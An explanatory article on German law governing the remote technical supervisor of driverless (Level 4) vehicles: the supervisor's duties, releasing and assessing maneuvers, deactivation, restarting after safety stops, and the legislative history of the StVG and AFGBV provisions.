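# Germany's technical supervisor for driverless vehicles: qualifications, staffing and decision authority

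## What a technical supervisor is under German law

In German road traffic law, the technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*) is the person who can switch off a driverless vehicle's driving function during operation and approve maneuvers that the vehicle may not carry out on its own. The supervisor does not drive and need not be on board, but can work from a control room in another town as long as the radio link holds.

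The rules are in two texts. The Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909) or StVG, regulates driverless operation in sections 1d to 1l, which parliament added in 2021. An ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) or AFGBV, gives the details on permits, staff and daily operation.

### Vehicles that need no driver

Engineers usually grade driving automation on a six-step scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), running from Level 0 to Level 5. Kizilirmak (2026), in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, calls it the most widely used classification in the world. At Level 3, a car drives itself under set conditions, but a human driver has to stay ready to take over. At Level 4, according to the trade fair IAA Transportation, the vehicle handles every driving task itself within defined operating conditions, and no driver has to step in. A Level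 4 vehicle may still be unable to cope with heavy snow or an unfamiliar town, but it has to deal with such limits safely because there may be nobody on board who can drive.

The StVG defines driverless vehicles by the type of driving function rather than by these numbers. An *automated* function (sections 1a and 1b) still requires a driver, who may look away from the road but must take back control when the system calls for it. With an *autonomous* driving function (section 1d), there is no driver. A vehicle falls into this class if it can perform the driving task by itself in a defined operating area and has the technical equipment listed in section 1e(2).

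German law sets a long list of technical requirements for driverless vehicles. The first, which does the most to shape the supervisor's job, is that the equipment must manage the driving without anyone intervening in the controls and without the supervisor permanently monitoring the trip. The vehicle must also comply with the traffic rules that otherwise bind drivers. Its accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority and may not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics. The vehicle must detect its own limits and maintain a stable, protected radio link to the supervisor.

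Section 1d(2) describes a defined operating area as public road space with fixed local boundaries, so it might be a single bus route or the streets of one district. Engineers use a related term, operational design domain, for all the conditions a driving system can handle, including weather. Kizilirmak describes how a robotaxi's software checks the route and weather against that domain before accepting a trip. The German operating area is legal as well as technical, since it exists only once a public authority has approved it.

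At the edge of the area the vehicle may not simply drive on. It has to enter the minimal-risk state, which section 1d(4) defines as a standstill in the safest place available, with the hazard lights on and with due regard for the traffic around it. Several other events lead to the same stop:

- the driving system reaches one of its limits, or a fault impairs it;
- the radio link breaks, or an intruder gains access to it;
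- the supervisor or a passenger deactivates the vehicle;
- the supervisor specifies a maneuver that would endanger people;
- the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule.

A van broken down beside a solid center line can cause the last kind of stop. Many human drivers would simply check for oncoming traffic and cross the line. A driverless vehicle may not decide to do so alone, because German law requires a person to make that decision.

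### The definition and the four duties

Section 1d(3) StVG defines the technical supervisor as the natural person ("diejenige natürliche Person") who can deactivate ("deaktivieren") the vehicle during operation and can release driving maneuvers for it ("Fahrmanöver freigeben kann"). In legal language, a natural person is a human being as opposed to a company. The statute therefore uses the term for an individual, although the German noun *Aufsicht* can also mean the activity of supervising or a body that does it.

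The definition has two elements, and a supervisor must meet both. One is the power to deactivate the vehicle. Deactivation ends the autonomous driving, and the vehicle then brings itself into the minimal-risk state. Section 1e(2) requires that passengers can also deactivate the vehicle at any time.

The other element is the power to release maneuvers. A release (*Freigabe*) is the supervisor's permission for an alternative maneuver, a way of continuing the trip that the vehicle may not carry out without that permission. The StVG gives passengers no such power, so the release distinguishes a supervisor from someone who can only stop the vehicle. The definition refers to two situations. In one, the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, and its system proposes a maneuver to the supervisor. In the other, something else prevents the driving function from continuing the trip,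 and the supervisor can specify a maneuver. In both cases, the vehicle carries out the maneuver itself.

All this describes what a supervisor *can* do. What a supervisor *must* do stands in section 1f(2), which lists four duties:

1. The supervisor must evaluate an alternative maneuver and clear the vehicle for it as soon as the system signals one, provided that the data allow a judgment of the situation and the maneuver does not endanger road safety.
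2. The supervisor must deactivate the autonomous driving function without delay as soon as the system signals that this is necessary.
3. The supervisor must evaluate the signals that the equipment sends about its own condition and, where necessary, start measures to keep traffic safe.
4. The supervisor must contact the passengers without delay when the vehicle enters the minimal-risk state, and must start whatever measures road safety then requires.

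Each of these duties begins when the vehicle sends a signal or stops. Section 1f(2) does not require the supervisor to watch the road while the vehicle is driving normally. This is consistent with the equipment rule in section 1e(2), which requires the vehicle to operate without permanent monitoring, and it makes the job very different from that of a safety driver in a test car.

### Who does what, and how the keeper fills the role

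The supervisor is one of five parties involved in driverless operation. The manufacturer builds the vehicle, assesses its risks, writes the operating manual, offers training to the people who will run it, and makes a binding declaration that it meets the technical requirements. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, KBA) examines the vehicle and issues its operating permit. The competent authority of the federal state approves the operating area, except on federal motorways, where the federal government's motorway company does so. The keeper (*Halter*), the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account, chooses that area, maintains the vehicle, stores its operating data and provides the supervisor. The supervisor carries out the four duties.

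An EU type approval can replace the KBA's operating permit. The Bundestag's research service noted in 2026 that such approvals for Level 4 vehicles so far cover only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles. A commercial passenger service needs a further permit under passenger transport law, as Kizilirmak points out. Section 1k StVG lets the armed forces, the police, fire brigades, rescue services and some other public bodies depart from parts of the rules when they use specially built or equipped vehicles for official tasks.

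Before approving an operating area under section 9 AFGBV, the authority must find that the vehicle, according to its operating permit, can handle the driving there by itself and that the roads meet the vehicle's technical requirements. The service may not impair the safety and flow of traffic or endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does. The authority can also forbid the keeper to carry passengers or goods for an initial period.

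Section 1f(1) StVG requires the vehicle's keeper to ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks. Under section 13(6) AFGBV, a keeper who meets the requirements of section 14 on technical education, manufacturer training, driving license and reliability can take on the role personally. An engineer who runs a single shuttle could do this, for example. A keeper who does not take on the role, such as a municipal transit company, must appoint a natural person who meets the requirements. In both cases the keeper must also supply the means to do the work, including the suitable rooms and IT systems that section 13(6) mentions.

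Approval of the operating area depends on meeting these staffing rules. With the application, the keeper must prove that deactivation and the release of maneuvers are possible at all times throughout the area, and declare that the necessary staff and equipment are in place. A keeper who later adds or replaces a supervisor must notify the authority without delay. A keeper whose only qualified supervisor resigns could lose the approval, because section 10 requires the authority to revoke it if it learns that the staffing conditions no longer hold. The vehicle may then no longer operate on public roads.

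### From the 2021 Act to late 2026

Germany first legislated for automated driving in 2017, but still required a driver. The Act of 12 July 2021, which took effect that month, allowed vehicles to operate without one. In its bill, the federal government argued that national rules were necessary because no harmonized international rules existed. The AFGBV followed on 1 July 2022. The government's draft of that ordinance presented the national framework as an interim arrangement that would make regular service possible until EU law caught up. Both the StVG and the AFGBV were most recently amended by an Act of 12 May 2026.

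The law gives the supervisor a different job in trials than in regular operation. Under section 1i StVG, the KBA can issue a trial permit for a vehicle used only to test or develop a driving function. The permit normally runs for up to four years, and the KBA extends it by two years at a time if the conditions are still met. State authorities approved these tests until the AFGBV came into force and the KBA took over, according to the KBA's *Testing approval* page. When an autonomous function is on trial, a technical supervisor must be on site and monitor the vehicle permanently. In regular operation, the supervisor can work remotely and respond when the vehicle signals.

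In September 2026, Kizilirmak wrote that Germany's Level 4 driverless passenger services were still mostly in trial and pilot operation, while companies in the United States and China ran more than 8,000 commercial robotaxis. *9 Jahre Testmodus* (Kellerhoff, 2026) reported that on 20 November the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, passed a resolution calling for larger model regions so that services could move more easily into regular operation.

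Two early shuttle projects have closed. The shuttle in Bad Birnbach, Germany's first autonomous bus line on public roads, stopped at the end of 2024 after carrying more than 110,000 passengers, and the one in Monheim am Rhein stopped in September 2025. The Monheim buses had an operator on board until the last day, so they provided little experience of remote supervision.

The closest example of regular driverless service is a truck with no cab and no one on board. In September 2026 the Swedish company Einride announced that its truck was making daily deliveries from a Lidl supermarket warehouse to a store in Edermünde, near Kassel, under a KBA permit that the company called the first of its kind. Kellerhoff (2026), in *Lidls fahrerloser Lkw*, reported that the truck drives about 400 meters, at night, at no more than 25 km/h, with a second vehicle as escort. Einride did not specify in its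 announcement whether the KBA issued a trial permit or an operating permit. The escort would fit the on-site supervision that trials require, and Lidl's head of operational logistics spoke of testing the technology "step by step".

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Momenta obtained a KBA permit to test robotaxis in urban areas throughout Germany, according to *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA*. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, plans to test its vehicles in Munich and wants to open a commercial service there toward the end of 2027.

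## How the vehicle asks for a maneuver to be released and how the supervisor decides

A decision about a maneuver starts with a signal from the vehicle. Suppose a delivery van is blocking a shuttle's lane on a street with one lane in each direction and a solid center line. The shuttle could pass only by crossing the line into the oncoming lane for a few meters, which is prohibited. Section 1e(2) of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* lists what the shuttle's equipment must be able to do in this situation, and section 1f(2) no. 1 sets out what the supervisor must do.

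### From the blocked lane to the request

The shuttle first enters the minimal-risk state, probably a few meters behind the van. Section 1e(2) no. 3 requires this stop when a vehicle could continue only by violating road traffic law. The shuttle therefore doesn't need a release if the van leaves enough room to pass on the near side of the line, or if the van's driver is already back behind the wheel and the shuttle can wait.

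The shuttle must next propose possible maneuvers for continuing the trip. No. 4(a) requires the equipment to do this by itself, so the supervisor does not have to draw a path on a map. The shuttle might propose to cross the line, pass the van at 10 km/h and return to its own lane after the next driveway.

Along with the proposal, the shuttle must supply data. No. 4(b) does not prescribe video, a number of cameras or a picture quality. It sets a purpose instead: the data must let the supervisor assess the situation and decide on the release. A bare text message that the lane is blocked would not achieve that. For the parked van, the supervisor would plausibly need these views:

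- along the oncoming lane, far enough to spot an approaching car in time;
- past the front of the van, where a pedestrian could step out;
- behind the shuttle, in case a cyclist is already overtaking it;
- of the planned path, including the place where the shuttle returns to its lane.

No. 9 requires the equipment to indicate to the supervisor, visibly, audibly or in some other perceptible way, that a release is needed. It also mentions sufficient time in reserve, but its grammar leaves open whether the phrase covers releases or only the need to deactivate the vehicle. The federal government read it as covering both in the explanatory memorandum printed with the bill (the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021)). The Act does not specify how many seconds are sufficient. Once the shuttle has stopped, a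 supervisor can usually take another half minute to study the pictures, as long as the stopped shuttle does not endanger others.

The Act does not expressly settle whether the shuttle may ask earlier, while it is still approaching the van, to avoid stopping. It provides for the proposal "in the case of" no. 3, the provision on stopping, which suggests that the stop comes first. An early request would save time on a long, straight street, but the supervisor would be judging a scene that is still changing.

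### When something other than a traffic rule blocks the trip

The solid line is only a legal obstacle, since the shuttle can detect the free lane and could drive there. Section 1e(3) covers "other impairments" that leave the equipment unable to manage the driving task by itself. In these cases the supervisor can specify a maneuver without waiting for the vehicle to find one.

Section 1e(3) is worded as a concession to manufacturers. In principle, a vehicle must cope with everything in its operating area without outside help, and the federal government stressed in its memorandum that this includes the weather and the operating hours. A vehicle that sometimes gets stuck would fall short of that standard. Its equipment is nevertheless sufficient under section 1e(3) if the supervisor can specify alternative maneuvers, and the vehicle can carry them out by itself and call on the supervisor in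 good time to specify one.

In the memorandum, the government gave two examples. In one, a traffic light is stuck on red because of a fault, and the vehicle has to drive through. In the other, a vehicle has stopped on the hard shoulder and drives on slowly to the nearest lay-by so that passengers can get out in a better place. The government expected the vehicle in such cases to be standing safely already, but unable to decide whether a particular maneuver is permissible. It excluded sudden problems that have to be resolved while driving. A shuttle must brake by itself if a child runs in front of it, because the supervisor is not there as an emergency driver.

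| | A traffic rule blocks the trip | Another impairment blocks the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Section 1e(2) nos. 3 and 4 | Section 1e(3) |
| Trigger | The vehicle could continue only by breaking a rule | The equipment cannot manage the driving task by itself |
| Source of the maneuver | The vehicle proposes it | The supervisor can specify it |
| Who drives | The vehicle | The vehicle |
| Shuttle behind the van | The oncoming lane is free, but the solid line is in the way | A loose tarpaulin on the van confuses the sensors, and the shuttle finds no path |

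The government did not separate the two cases as sharply as the table does. It discussed an obstacle on a road with a solid line under section 1e(3), although there a traffic rule prevents the vehicle from continuing. Driving through a stuck red light would also break a rule as written. The government also expected vehicles to propose maneuvers under section 1e(3), with the supervisor specifying them "where possible". Under the Act's wording, the parked van belongs under nos. 3 and 4, because the shuttle could continue only by breaking a rule. The classification makes little difference to the supervisor, since section 1f(2) no. 1 applies the same test to both cases. It matters more for the vehicle's own check of the maneuver, which the Act expressly requires only when the supervisor has specified the maneuver.

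### What the supervisor has to assess

The technical supervisor must release a maneuver if the system signals for it, the data are good enough to judge it by, and the maneuver would not endanger road safety.

The second condition concerns what the supervisor can know. If the shuttle needs 25 meters in the oncoming lane and drives at 10 km/h, it will be there for about nine seconds. A car approaching at 50 km/h covers 125 meters in that time, so the supervisor has to see at least 125 meters of empty road beyond the point where the shuttle returns to its lane. If three more seconds pass between the camera image and the moment the shuttle moves, the supervisor has to see about 40 meters more. The law sets no such distances, but a supervisor whose camera view ends at a bend 60 meters away cannot responsibly conclude that the lane is free.

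Under the third condition, the supervisor has to think through the maneuver as well as look at the pictures. The supervisor checks whether somebody is about to open the van's door, whether there is a gap in the parked cars beyond the van or the shuttle will be stuck in the oncoming lane, and whether an impatient driver behind the shuttle is pulling out. The supervisor may also want to know whether the van is parked or its driver is only dropping off a parcel. If it is only a delivery, the shuttle may be able to continue lawfully in a minute and would have little reason to cross the line.

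Section 1f(2) no. 1 covers maneuvers that the system "indicates" to the supervisor. That wording fits maneuvers the vehicle proposes but is awkward for those the supervisor specifies. Because the provision expressly refers to section 1e(3), the sensible reading is that supervisors must apply the same test to both.

### Why this is not a general duty to approve

Unlike the enacted law, the government's draft of March 2021 amounted to a duty to approve the vehicle's proposals. The supervisor had to clear the vehicle for an alternative maneuver as soon as the system indicated one and the data allowed an assessment. The draft provision did not list assessing the maneuver as a task, and it contained no safety condition. Read literally, it would have obliged a supervisor to release the shuttle even with a bus plainly visible in the oncoming lane, because the vehicle had proposed the maneuver and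 the images were clear enough to assess it.

The government presumably did not want that result. In its memorandum, which is not part of the law's text, it wrote in one place that the supervisor has to assess and release the proposed maneuver, and in another that the supervisor should release it "gegebenenfalls" (where appropriate).

On 26 March 2021, the Bundesrat objected that the draft could give the impression that the supervisor must always release some movement, since people normally understand a driving maneuver as a movement of the vehicle. Yet a vehicle may have stopped in front of an obstacle to avoid an accident, and leaving it there for the time being may be the only safe option. The Bundesrat asked for a review of whether the provision needed clarification, and the government agreed. The Bundesregierung's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2021)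 contains both the Bundesrat's comments and the government's reply.

The Bundestag's transport committee rewrote the provision on 19 May 2021, as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021) documents. It made three changes, all of which are still in the Act:

1. It added the words "zu bewerten", so that the supervisor must *assess* the maneuver as well as release it.
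2. It added the small word "ihr". The data must now allow *the supervisor* to judge the situation, where the draft had required only that they allow a judgment.
3. It added the condition that carrying out the maneuver does not endanger road safety.

The committee explained in a single sentence that the new wording made the supervisor's duties more specific. It made the release conditional instead of defining "maneuver", the term that had troubled the Bundesrat. This deals with the same problem, because the supervisor has no duty to release a maneuver if no safe one is available.

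The supervisor must assess every maneuver that the vehicle indicates, but has to release it only if the data are good enough and the maneuver is safe. If either condition fails, the supervisor may lawfully refuse or wait. If both are met, the wording of the provision gives the supervisor a duty to approve. For example, a supervisor who can see an empty road and a safe path may not leave passengers behind a van because the shift is nearly over. The words "as soon as" in the provision also mean that the supervisor should not delay the release without a reason.

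In the example, the supervisor sees on the cameras that a bus is approaching and does not release the maneuver, so the shuttle stays where it is. Twenty seconds later, the bus has passed and the lane is empty, and the supervisor releases the maneuver. Both decisions follow from the same provision, and no deadline required the supervisor to decide while the bus was approaching.

If the supervisor has to keep refusing the maneuver, for example because roadworks have narrowed the oncoming lane and the shuttle does not fit, the shuttle stays behind the van in the minimal-risk state. The supervisor must then contact the passengers and secure the traffic, which could include getting someone to move the van. The Bundesrat had argued that even leaving a vehicle in place requires a decision, because the stationary vehicle may itself be an obstacle. The Act does not require a formal release for staying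 put, but the duty to secure traffic covers the danger the Bundesrat had in mind.

### Whether a release can permit a breach of the traffic rules

If the supervisor releases the shuttle, it will cross a line that drivers may not cross. The Act does not expressly suspend the traffic rules for a released maneuver, but it does presuppose that such maneuvers can take place. No. 4 requires the vehicle to propose ways of continuing exactly when continuing would break a rule, which would be pointless if the supervisor could never approve one.

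The German federal government explained in its memorandum on section 1f that some proposed maneuvers would violate general rules, and that the supervisor's task is to release them as permissible in the specific situation. Its example, which closely resembles the parked van, is a vehicle using the oncoming lane to drive around a crashed car. On this reasoning, the supervisor finds that the maneuver is permissible in that situation, rather than granting an exemption as an authority might.

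Elsewhere in the memorandum, the government compared this with how human drivers cooperate to get around such an obstacle. It wrote that this cooperation only "supposedly" breaks the rules, citing section 6 of the Road Traffic Regulations (*Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, StVO), which gives oncoming traffic priority when someone passes an obstacle. The government assumed that early driverless vehicles would be unable to make this kind of judgment.

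The argument is practical, but the government did not identify the rule that makes crossing the line permissible. If any careful driver may cross it to pass a parked van, the shuttle would not be breaking the law and no. 3 would not apply. If careful drivers may not cross it, a sentence in a memorandum cannot change that, because courts use such reasons to interpret a law but are not bound by them. A change by the Bundestag committee offers some further support for the government's argument. The draft required vehicles to *observe* the traffic rules. The committee replaced this with a verb that means to *conform* to them, and explained that vehicles must do so with equivalent effect. That leaves some room for a maneuver that serves the purpose of a rule while departing from its letter, but the support is weak because the committee did not mention releases in this connection.

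The best reading is that a supervisor may release a maneuver that breaks a traffic rule as written, because section 1e(2) no. 4 would otherwise have no function. But the supervisor may do so only if the trip cannot continue in any other way and the maneuver does not endanger road safety. A supervisor could not let a late shuttle exceed the speed limit to catch up, because running late does not prevent the shuttle from continuing its trip.

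Section 1g requires the keeper to store the number and times of releases and the commands that the vehicle receives from outside. The events that trigger storage include interventions by the supervisor and unplanned lane changes. In its memorandum, the government gave crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle as an example of a conflict situation that should be recorded. It also wanted to see when releases become frequent, since that can reveal a vehicle that is performing poorly. Section 1g does not list refusals separately. A refusal would appear in the data if the supervisor sent it to the vehicle as a command, but not necessarily if the supervisor simply waited.

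### What happens after the release, and when the vehicle refuses

Once the supervisor releases the maneuver, the shuttle calculates the exact path and speed and drives around the van by itself. The supervisor has no steering wheel or pedals to control the shuttle, which is one reason the law does not treat a release as driving.

Releasing a maneuver does not switch off the vehicle's own safety functions. When the supervisor specifies a maneuver, Section 1e(2) no. 5 also requires the vehicle to check it and to enter the minimal-risk state instead if the maneuver would endanger people in traffic or bystanders.

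Suppose the tarpaulin has confused the shuttle, and the supervisor tells it to pass the van on the left. A child then steps out from in front of the van, where no camera could see them. The shuttle detects the child, so it must not pull out and stays in the minimal-risk state. The Act gives the supervisor no power to override the vehicle at this point. The supervisor has to reassess the situation, and can then wait and try again or specify a different maneuver, which the shuttle must check in the same way.

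No. 5 does not mention maneuvers that the vehicle itself has proposed, perhaps because a vehicle should not propose a maneuver that it classifies as dangerous. A proposal can still become dangerous while the supervisor is reviewing it, for example if a cyclist turns into the street. The vehicle's general duties cover this case, because its accident-avoidance system must work to prevent and reduce damage whether or not somebody has released the maneuver. The cyclist should therefore be as safe as the child, whose case falls under no. 5.

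The supervisor's check is broader than the vehicle's. The vehicle must reject a specified maneuver if it would endanger people. The supervisor must consider road safety as a whole and also judge whether departing from the traffic rule is acceptable. The vehicle does not have to repeat that judgment about the rule, because it requested it from the supervisor. The vehicle moves only if the maneuver passes both safety checks.

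In its reply to the Bundesrat, the Bundesregierung described the supervisor's powers more narrowly than the Act does. It wrote that the supervisor can intervene only when the vehicle requests it, and can then only release maneuvers the vehicle has proposed or deactivate the vehicle. The government was arguing against stricter liability for supervisors at the time, and describing their powers narrowly helped its case. But section 1e(3) also allows supervisors to specify maneuvers, and section 1e(2) no. 8 requires that they be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. The government was right that the Act provides for the release of a maneuver only after a signal from the vehicle.

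### Practical difficulties with the vehicle's check

The Act does not specify when the driving function may rely on the supervisor's release of a maneuver. Fischer, Hartmann and Bahn (2025) found this unclear in a German Aerospace Center (DLR) project that is preparing a driverless vehicle with interchangeable passenger and freight capsules for trials in Braunschweig from 2027. They presented lessons from the project in *Simulationsbasierte Absicherung und Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung von automatisierten Fahrzeugen anhand eines praktischen Beispiels* at a conference on vehicle approval in November 2025. They distinguished between checking that a maneuver is technically feasible and validating the maneuver itself.

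In the tarpaulin example, the supervisor sees on the camera that the obstacle is only a sheet of plastic moving in the wind and specifies a path around it, but the shuttle's software still classifies it as a possible pedestrian. If the software checks only whether the path is wide enough and the brakes work, the shuttle will drive. If it validates the whole maneuver, it will reject the path, and the supervisor cannot correct the error that stopped the shuttle. But software that lets the supervisor override its classification might also let the shuttle drive when the supervisor has overlooked a real pedestrian.

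The wording of no. 5 favors the stricter check, at least where people could be in danger. A test of technical feasibility alone would not show whether the maneuver endangers anyone. The Act leaves open how certain the software has to be before it rejects a maneuver, and whether the software may take the supervisor's view of the scene into account. The wording of no. 5 has not changed since 2021. Fischer and colleagues proposed discussing examples from projects and amending the AFGBV. Their slides describe problems that arose while preparing a trial and do not count failed releases in service, so they cannot show how often a vehicle and its supervisor would disagree.

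They also reported that reliably detecting people and telling them apart from objects still takes a great deal of technical effort, which suggests that false alarms could be a real burden. They listed interpreting police hand signals among the requirements that are hard to meet, so the shuttle might still stop and send a request even if a police officer were waving traffic past the van. The government had told the Bundesrat in 2021 that driverless vehicles must follow police signals anyway, as part of the traffic rules.

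The radio link causes a further difficulty. Fischer and colleagues asked what the Act means by a "sufficiently stable" connection and how long a vehicle may drive without one. They favored a model from the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA), in which a timer starts when the link fails and the vehicle's reaction depends on whether the interruption lasts less than 10 seconds, 10 to 20 seconds or longer.

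The shuttle needs about nine seconds to pass the van. If the link fails halfway through, an immediate stop would leave it in the oncoming lane. That would fit poorly with the definition of the minimal-risk state, which is based on stopping in the safest place available. The government added in its memorandum that a vehicle should stop at the next opportunity, without necessarily braking hard. The shuttle should therefore finish passing the van, return to its own lane and stop there.

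## Deactivating the vehicle and ending a safety stop

A release gets a stopped vehicle moving again. The supervisor can also end autonomous driving at any time, even without a signal from the vehicle. Many stops begin without the supervisor, who then has to find out why the vehicle stopped and decide when it may drive on.

### Deactivation and status signals

The word "deactivating" is slightly misleading, because the software must still bring the vehicle into the minimal-risk state afterwards. If the supervisor deactivates a shuttle traveling at 30 km/h, the shuttle keeps its steering until it reaches that state.

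The supervisor may deactivate the vehicle in more situations than the law requires. For example, a supervisor may stop the shuttle because a passenger has reported smoke in the cabin, but is required to do so only once the system signals that it is necessary. This duty should rarely matter, because the vehicle must already stop by itself when it reaches a limit or develops a serious fault. It serves as a backup in case the vehicle reports a problem but keeps driving.

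The supervisor learns about a vehicle's condition mostly from the vehicle's own checks. Annex 1 no. 5 of the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV) requires the vehicle to monitor its driving equipment constantly and to enter the minimal-risk state if an impairment affects anything it needs to drive safely. A vehicle without conventional controls, such as a steering wheel and pedals, must also report the impairment to the supervisor without delay. If a vehicle has such controls, its autonomous function must stay locked until the impairment is gone.

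After a defect, the vehicle must use a separate emergency driving function to reach its stopping place. Annex 1 no. 3 limits this function to walking pace with the hazard lights on. A shuttle that loses a sensor at 30 km/h would therefore slow to walking pace and continue to the next lay-by, which would take about a minute if the lay-by were 100 meters away.

The StVG requires the supervisor to evaluate these signals but does not explain what each signal means. The ordinance gives a checksum error in the engine control unit's memory as an example of a fault entry. Few supervisors would know offhand whether a shuttle with that error can finish its trip. The answer should be in the operating manual, which under Annex 1 no. 7.1 is partly meant to help the supervisor react correctly to faults. The manufacturer must describe in it the measures to take when something goes wrong, the limits of the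 technical functions, and who may do what. The KBA examines the manual before it grants the operating permit, and the manufacturer must give it to the keeper with the vehicle.

### Contacting the passengers

The law requires the supervisor to contact the passengers after a stop but does not specify what to tell them. Passengers in a shuttle that has stopped beside a busy road will want to know whether to stay seated, and the supervisor will want to know whether anyone is hurt. The supervisor can also ask passengers about the cause of the stop. If one of them pressed the stop button because a child had fallen over, the supervisor may learn this faster by asking than by reading fault codes.

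The keeper has to provide the equipment for this. The explanatory memorandum in the transport ministry's draft of the AFGBV, *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), lists what a control room needs, including monitors that show the vehicle's surroundings, a way to talk to passengers and other road users, and unmistakable signals for when the supervisor should release a maneuver or bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

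### From the stop to the restart

Section 14(3) AFGBV sets out what has to happen before the vehicle may leave the minimal-risk state. In the ordinary case, the supervisor works through these steps:

1. Investigate what triggered the stop.
2. Investigate whether the stop was necessary.
3. Document the result.
4. If there is no defect, end the minimal-risk state. If there is one, keep the autonomous function out of use until somebody has fixed it for good.

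When a shuttle is stopped behind a parked van, the first two steps may take only seconds, because the shuttle has already reported that it cannot continue without crossing a solid line and the supervisor can see the van. Section 14(3) makes no exception for routine stops, so the supervisor must still document the finding before the release procedure can get the shuttle moving.

The second step still allows the supervisor to end an unnecessary stop. If the shuttle has mistaken a loose tarpaulin for a pedestrian, the supervisor can do so after recording that nobody was in danger. But if the same false alarm recurs at the same place every morning, a sensor may be faulty, and a fault would trigger the stricter rule for defects. The ordinance does not define "defect", so the supervisor has to judge what counts as a fault and what is an ordinary limit of the software.

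It is also unclear how long the keeper or supervisor must retain the record. Section 13(4) requires signed reports on maintenance, inspections and further *Untersuchungen* (examinations), and sets a retention period of six months. Section 14(3) uses the same German word for the supervisor's investigation, so the six-month period may apply to that record too. However, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr explained the reporting rule as a way to check that keepers maintain their vehicles properly, which suggests it did not have the supervisor's notes in mind.

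Annex 1 no. 2 adds a technical lock for vehicles without conventional controls, which can leave the minimal-risk state only if the supervisor initiates it. If the van drives off while the shuttle is stopped behind it in that state, the shuttle must still wait for the supervisor, even though the lane is free and it could lawfully continue. Annex 1 no. 2 does not impose this lock on vehicles with a steering wheel, but the supervisor's duty to investigate first applies to both kinds of vehicle.

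After a defect, the wording of section 14(3) requires the supervisor to drive the vehicle manually until the fault is fixed. In practice, a supervisor in a control room 100 kilometers away does not have to travel to the vehicle, because section 14(2) allows a helper with the right driving license to drive it manually. A mechanic can also repair the vehicle where it stands, for example by replacing a faulty sensor. In its memorandum, the ministry treated repair and manual driving as alternatives and said the rule was meant to keep defective driverless vehicles out of traffic, which a repair on the spot does equally well.

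Under Annex 1 no. 4, a vehicle needs a driver's seat to be driven manually faster than walking pace. A person can move a shuttle without one only at walking pace, using a remote control and staying within six meters of the vehicle. At 6 km/h, driving to a depot two kilometers away takes 20 minutes, so a tow truck would often be the better choice.

### When the stopped vehicle endangers traffic

If the stationary vehicle endangers the safety and flow of traffic, Section 14(3) requires its removal from the road space without delay, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored driving data. For example, a shuttle that has broken down just behind a blind bend should be moved before anyone studies its fault codes.

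The stored data can support a fairly detailed investigation. Besides releases and commands from outside, Annex 2 lists the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, the times of deactivations, fault entries with the software version, and the delay and bandwidth of the radio link. But section 15(2) allows only the KBA and the competent authority to use this data, and only to check compliance with the permits. The AFGBV does not explain how this fits with the supervisor's investigation. Section 14(3) is best read as implying an exception, because the supervisor could not otherwise carry out the duty that section imposes.

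The digital industry association Bitkom considers the removal rule impractical. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that a broken-down vehicle can be safe without leaving the road space, and that hauling it away at once would create avoidable logistical work. Bitkom wants driverless vehicles to be held to the same standard as conventional ones, which people may leave in the road space if they park them properly and safely.

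Much of this objection does not apply, because Section 14(3) covers only stops that themselves create a danger. It does not require anyone to remove a shuttle standing safely in a lay-by. "Without delay" in German law means without culpable delay, so a keeper does not breach the rule merely because the tow truck needs half an hour. The rule also helps the supervisor in one respect, since the vehicle could not otherwise leave before the investigation was complete.

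The comparison with conventional cars is also weak because a driver who breaks down can put out a warning triangle, wave other cars past or push the car to the side, while a driverless shuttle may have nobody on board to do any of this. Bitkom itself points out elsewhere in its paper that the rules on warning triangles and on conduct after accidents still assume a human driver. Until somebody reaches the shuttle, its hazard lights may be the only warning, which is a good reason to move it out of the way quickly.

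Bitkom has a better point about where the vehicle has to go. Section 14(3) requires its removal from the *Straßenraum*, the road space, which can include parking bays as well as traffic lanes. If a helper moves the shuttle from behind the bend into a parking bay 50 meters away, the danger is over, but on a literal reading the vehicle still has to leave. A duty to remove it from the dangerous spot would protect traffic just as well. In its memorandum, the ministry explains the rules on investigation and repair but gives no reason for this wider wording.

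### A broken radio link and the words "at any time"

If the radio link fails, the supervisor can no longer see the vehicle's surroundings, release a maneuver or deactivate the vehicle, so the vehicle has to stop by itself. Once the link returns, section 14(3) applies as it does to any other stop, so the supervisor has to establish what happened before the trip continues. If the link stays down, a shuttle without conventional controls cannot resume its trip, and somebody has to go to it. The duty to contact the passengers continues during the outage, so a keeper would be wise to provide a second channel, such as a telephone connection on another network.

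Section 8(1) no. 2 requires the keeper to prove that deactivation and release are possible "zu jeder Zeit" (at any time). This duty goes back to the committees of the Bundesrat. Under the ministry's draft of February 2022, the keeper only had to declare that both were possible, while the authority had to find that the supervisor could intervene at any time. In the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2022), dated 6 May, the committees proposed that the keeper should prove it instead and that the authority should no longer have to make its own finding.

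Because no connection can be guaranteed, the committees called it unrealistic to expect officials to establish in advance that intervention would always be possible. They warned that the draft would make approval objectively impossible. They therefore also proposed that authorities disregard unforeseeable circumstances, such as force majeure, when assessing an operating area. They considered this acceptable because the vehicle would enter the minimal-risk state in such a case. The current AFGBV contains both changes.

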